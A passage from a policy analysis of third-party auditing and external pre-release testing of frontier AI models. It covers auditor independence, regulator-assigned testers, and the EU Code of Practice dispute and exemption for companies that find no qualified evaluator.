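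Random checks might also discourage developers from designing models to fall just below a threshold. With three checks among 33 models, each model has a 9% chance of selection, which is probably too low to change a company's plans unless the penalty for manipulating a screen is severe.

### Who should choose the models and the testers?

The developer knows most about its own model and can arrange a test earliest. But it is also harmed by delays and has the most to lose from an embarrassing result. Even so, current rules often let the developer choose its examiner. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), developers in Illinois must retain their own independent auditors. The six companies in the White House agreement will also hire their own auditors, and Stan reports that the agreement sets no deadline for their work.

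*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that letting companies choose their auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the findings, an auditor may go easy on a client to win future work. Other professions have treated a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. This standard is hard to meet in AI because there are few frontier developers. An auditor with six equal clients would get about 17% of its fees from each. Insurers, an industry levy or a regulator-run fund could pay the auditors instead. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds little evidence on how well these alternatives work and does not recommend one.

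An auditor's reputation provides some protection. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of Enron, an energy company that had committed fraud. But that came only after the damage was done, and reputation is a weak safeguard when the public cannot see most of an AI audit.

Testers who choose which models to test are less concerned about a developer's release date. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, they consider both a system's expected risk and what they would learn from testing it. Learning is a legitimate aim because it improves later tests, but it may lead testers to choose an unusual model over a more dangerous one that needs only routine work. Testers paid for each evaluation also earn more by selecting more models.

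Regulators can compare models from different companies and, if the law allows, compel developers to cooperate. But they may lack staff, and both industry and politicians can pressure them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. The center's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that there is little agreement on the key risks, so giving a regulator the decision will not settle what to test for.

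California's AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone else from offering AI audits. Virginia has told a legislative commission to study licensing for auditors. These measures may exclude unqualified auditors, but they don't stop developers from picking the most lenient auditor who qualifies.

It would be better for the regulator to set the triggers and assign an approved tester to each selected model. The tester would decide how thoroughly to test, and the developer would supply information and correct factual errors. This would remove the developer's control over the choice without requiring the regulator to employ every specialist. It would also take longer to arrange, especially while some risks have only one or two qualified teams.

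### The dispute over external testing by default

The first draft of the EU's Code of Practice called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by the AI Office and other evaluators, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. Companies objected to this draft and later ones, while advocates of external testing tried to remove the exceptions.

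Soder and Oueslati wanted external assessment by default, with an exemption only if a company found no qualified assessor in a four-week search. They cited the conflict of interest in self-testing and the weak position of European start-ups that build products on large models. A carmaker can demand certificates from its suppliers, but a start-up usually has to accept a large AI company's terms, so independent tests would give it reliable information that it could not otherwise demand. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, welcomed changes in the third draft that made it harder for companies to exclude themselves.

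Microsoft set out the case against a mandate in two papers. Its entry in the German parliament's register of lobbying, Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), records that it sent papers to the economics ministry in February and April 2025. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* asked the Code to recognise outside work after release, such as independent research and bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* argued that external assessment should be optional. The Code should encourage it before release only if three conditions were all met:

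- The model posed additional risks compared with existing ones.
- The company lacked the expertise to assess those risks itself.
- The company could find qualified outside assessors.

Microsoft argued that the AI Act allows internal testing, that few outsiders had the right expertise and that nobody had yet established how to tell whether their tests were valid. Euronews (2025) reported that the lobby group CCIA also complained of "burdensome external risk assessments".

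Microsoft was right about the Act and about the shortage of assessors. But its condition about expertise does not address the conflict of interest, because a company with excellent staff still gains from a favourable result. The condition could also exclude many important models from external testing, because the companies that build the strongest models tend to have the most in-house expertise. In the example, if half of the models that one screen selected went without an external test because their companies had enough expertise, 2.4 of the four models that warranted testing would not be tested externally.

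After a model is released, thousands of researchers can look for flaws that a small team would miss. But attackers may already have the model by then, so testing after release is better as a supplement to testing before release than as a replacement.

The final Code made external testing the default, as advocates had wanted. A company can skip the external test if its model is similarly safe to an earlier one or if the company fails to appoint qualified evaluators. These exemptions are similar to two of Microsoft's conditions. Having its own experts does not exempt a company. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) praised the requirement but noted that companies keep considerable discretion over which risks they accept. Its author had contributed feedback to the Code.

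Some members of the European Parliament alleged that weaker provisions on risk assessment had entered the Code at the last minute, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* describes a report in which two campaign groups accused large technology companies of trying to weaken the Code and said they had "structural advantages" in the drafting process.

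### When a company finds no qualified evaluator

Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a company can go without an external test if it searches early for evaluators, promptly notifies those it identifies, still fails to appoint one, and accounts for the added uncertainty in its risk assessment. One example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days, the same length as the four weeks Soder and Oueslati proposed.

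The exemption keeps the shortage of testers from blocking every release, but it allocates their time badly. Suppose testers can examine only four of the 11 models that the "either" rule selects in the example. If companies book them in an order unrelated to risk, they will examine on average 1.4 of the models that warrant testing. If they take the models with two flags first, they will examine 2.7. The Code doesn't rank models this way, so a dangerous model can go untested because its developer started looking for testers a few weeks after a competitor did.

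A company could also "fail to appoint" an evaluator when one is available, because the evaluator might refuse a contract that pays too little or restricts what it can publish. The Code requires companies to give evaluators adequate access, information and time, and forbids them to store or analyse evaluators' test inputs without permission. But it doesn't set a fair price or a right to publish, and a company could argue that a breakdown in negotiations counts as a failed search.

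Soder and Oueslati expected a default requirement to attract new evaluators by making them confident that companies would need their services. The exemption preserves much of that effect. Once a qualified team is available for a given risk, companies can no longer easily claim that they couldn't find one, so the team can expect customers. But companies have little reason to help create such a team, because the shortage saves them the cost of a test and about a month's delay. Grants, competitions and public testing institutes, which Soder and Oueslati also recommended, would address the shortage more directly.

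The EU could change the incentive by charging a company that fails to appoint an evaluator roughly what the test would have cost. The money could fund training for specialists in the risk that went untested. The AI Office could also publish the number of failed searches for evaluators for each risk, to show funders and prospective evaluators where the shortages were worst. Small companies would need a lower charge or an exemption, since the Code already recognises that they may need help from the AI Office to arrange external tests.
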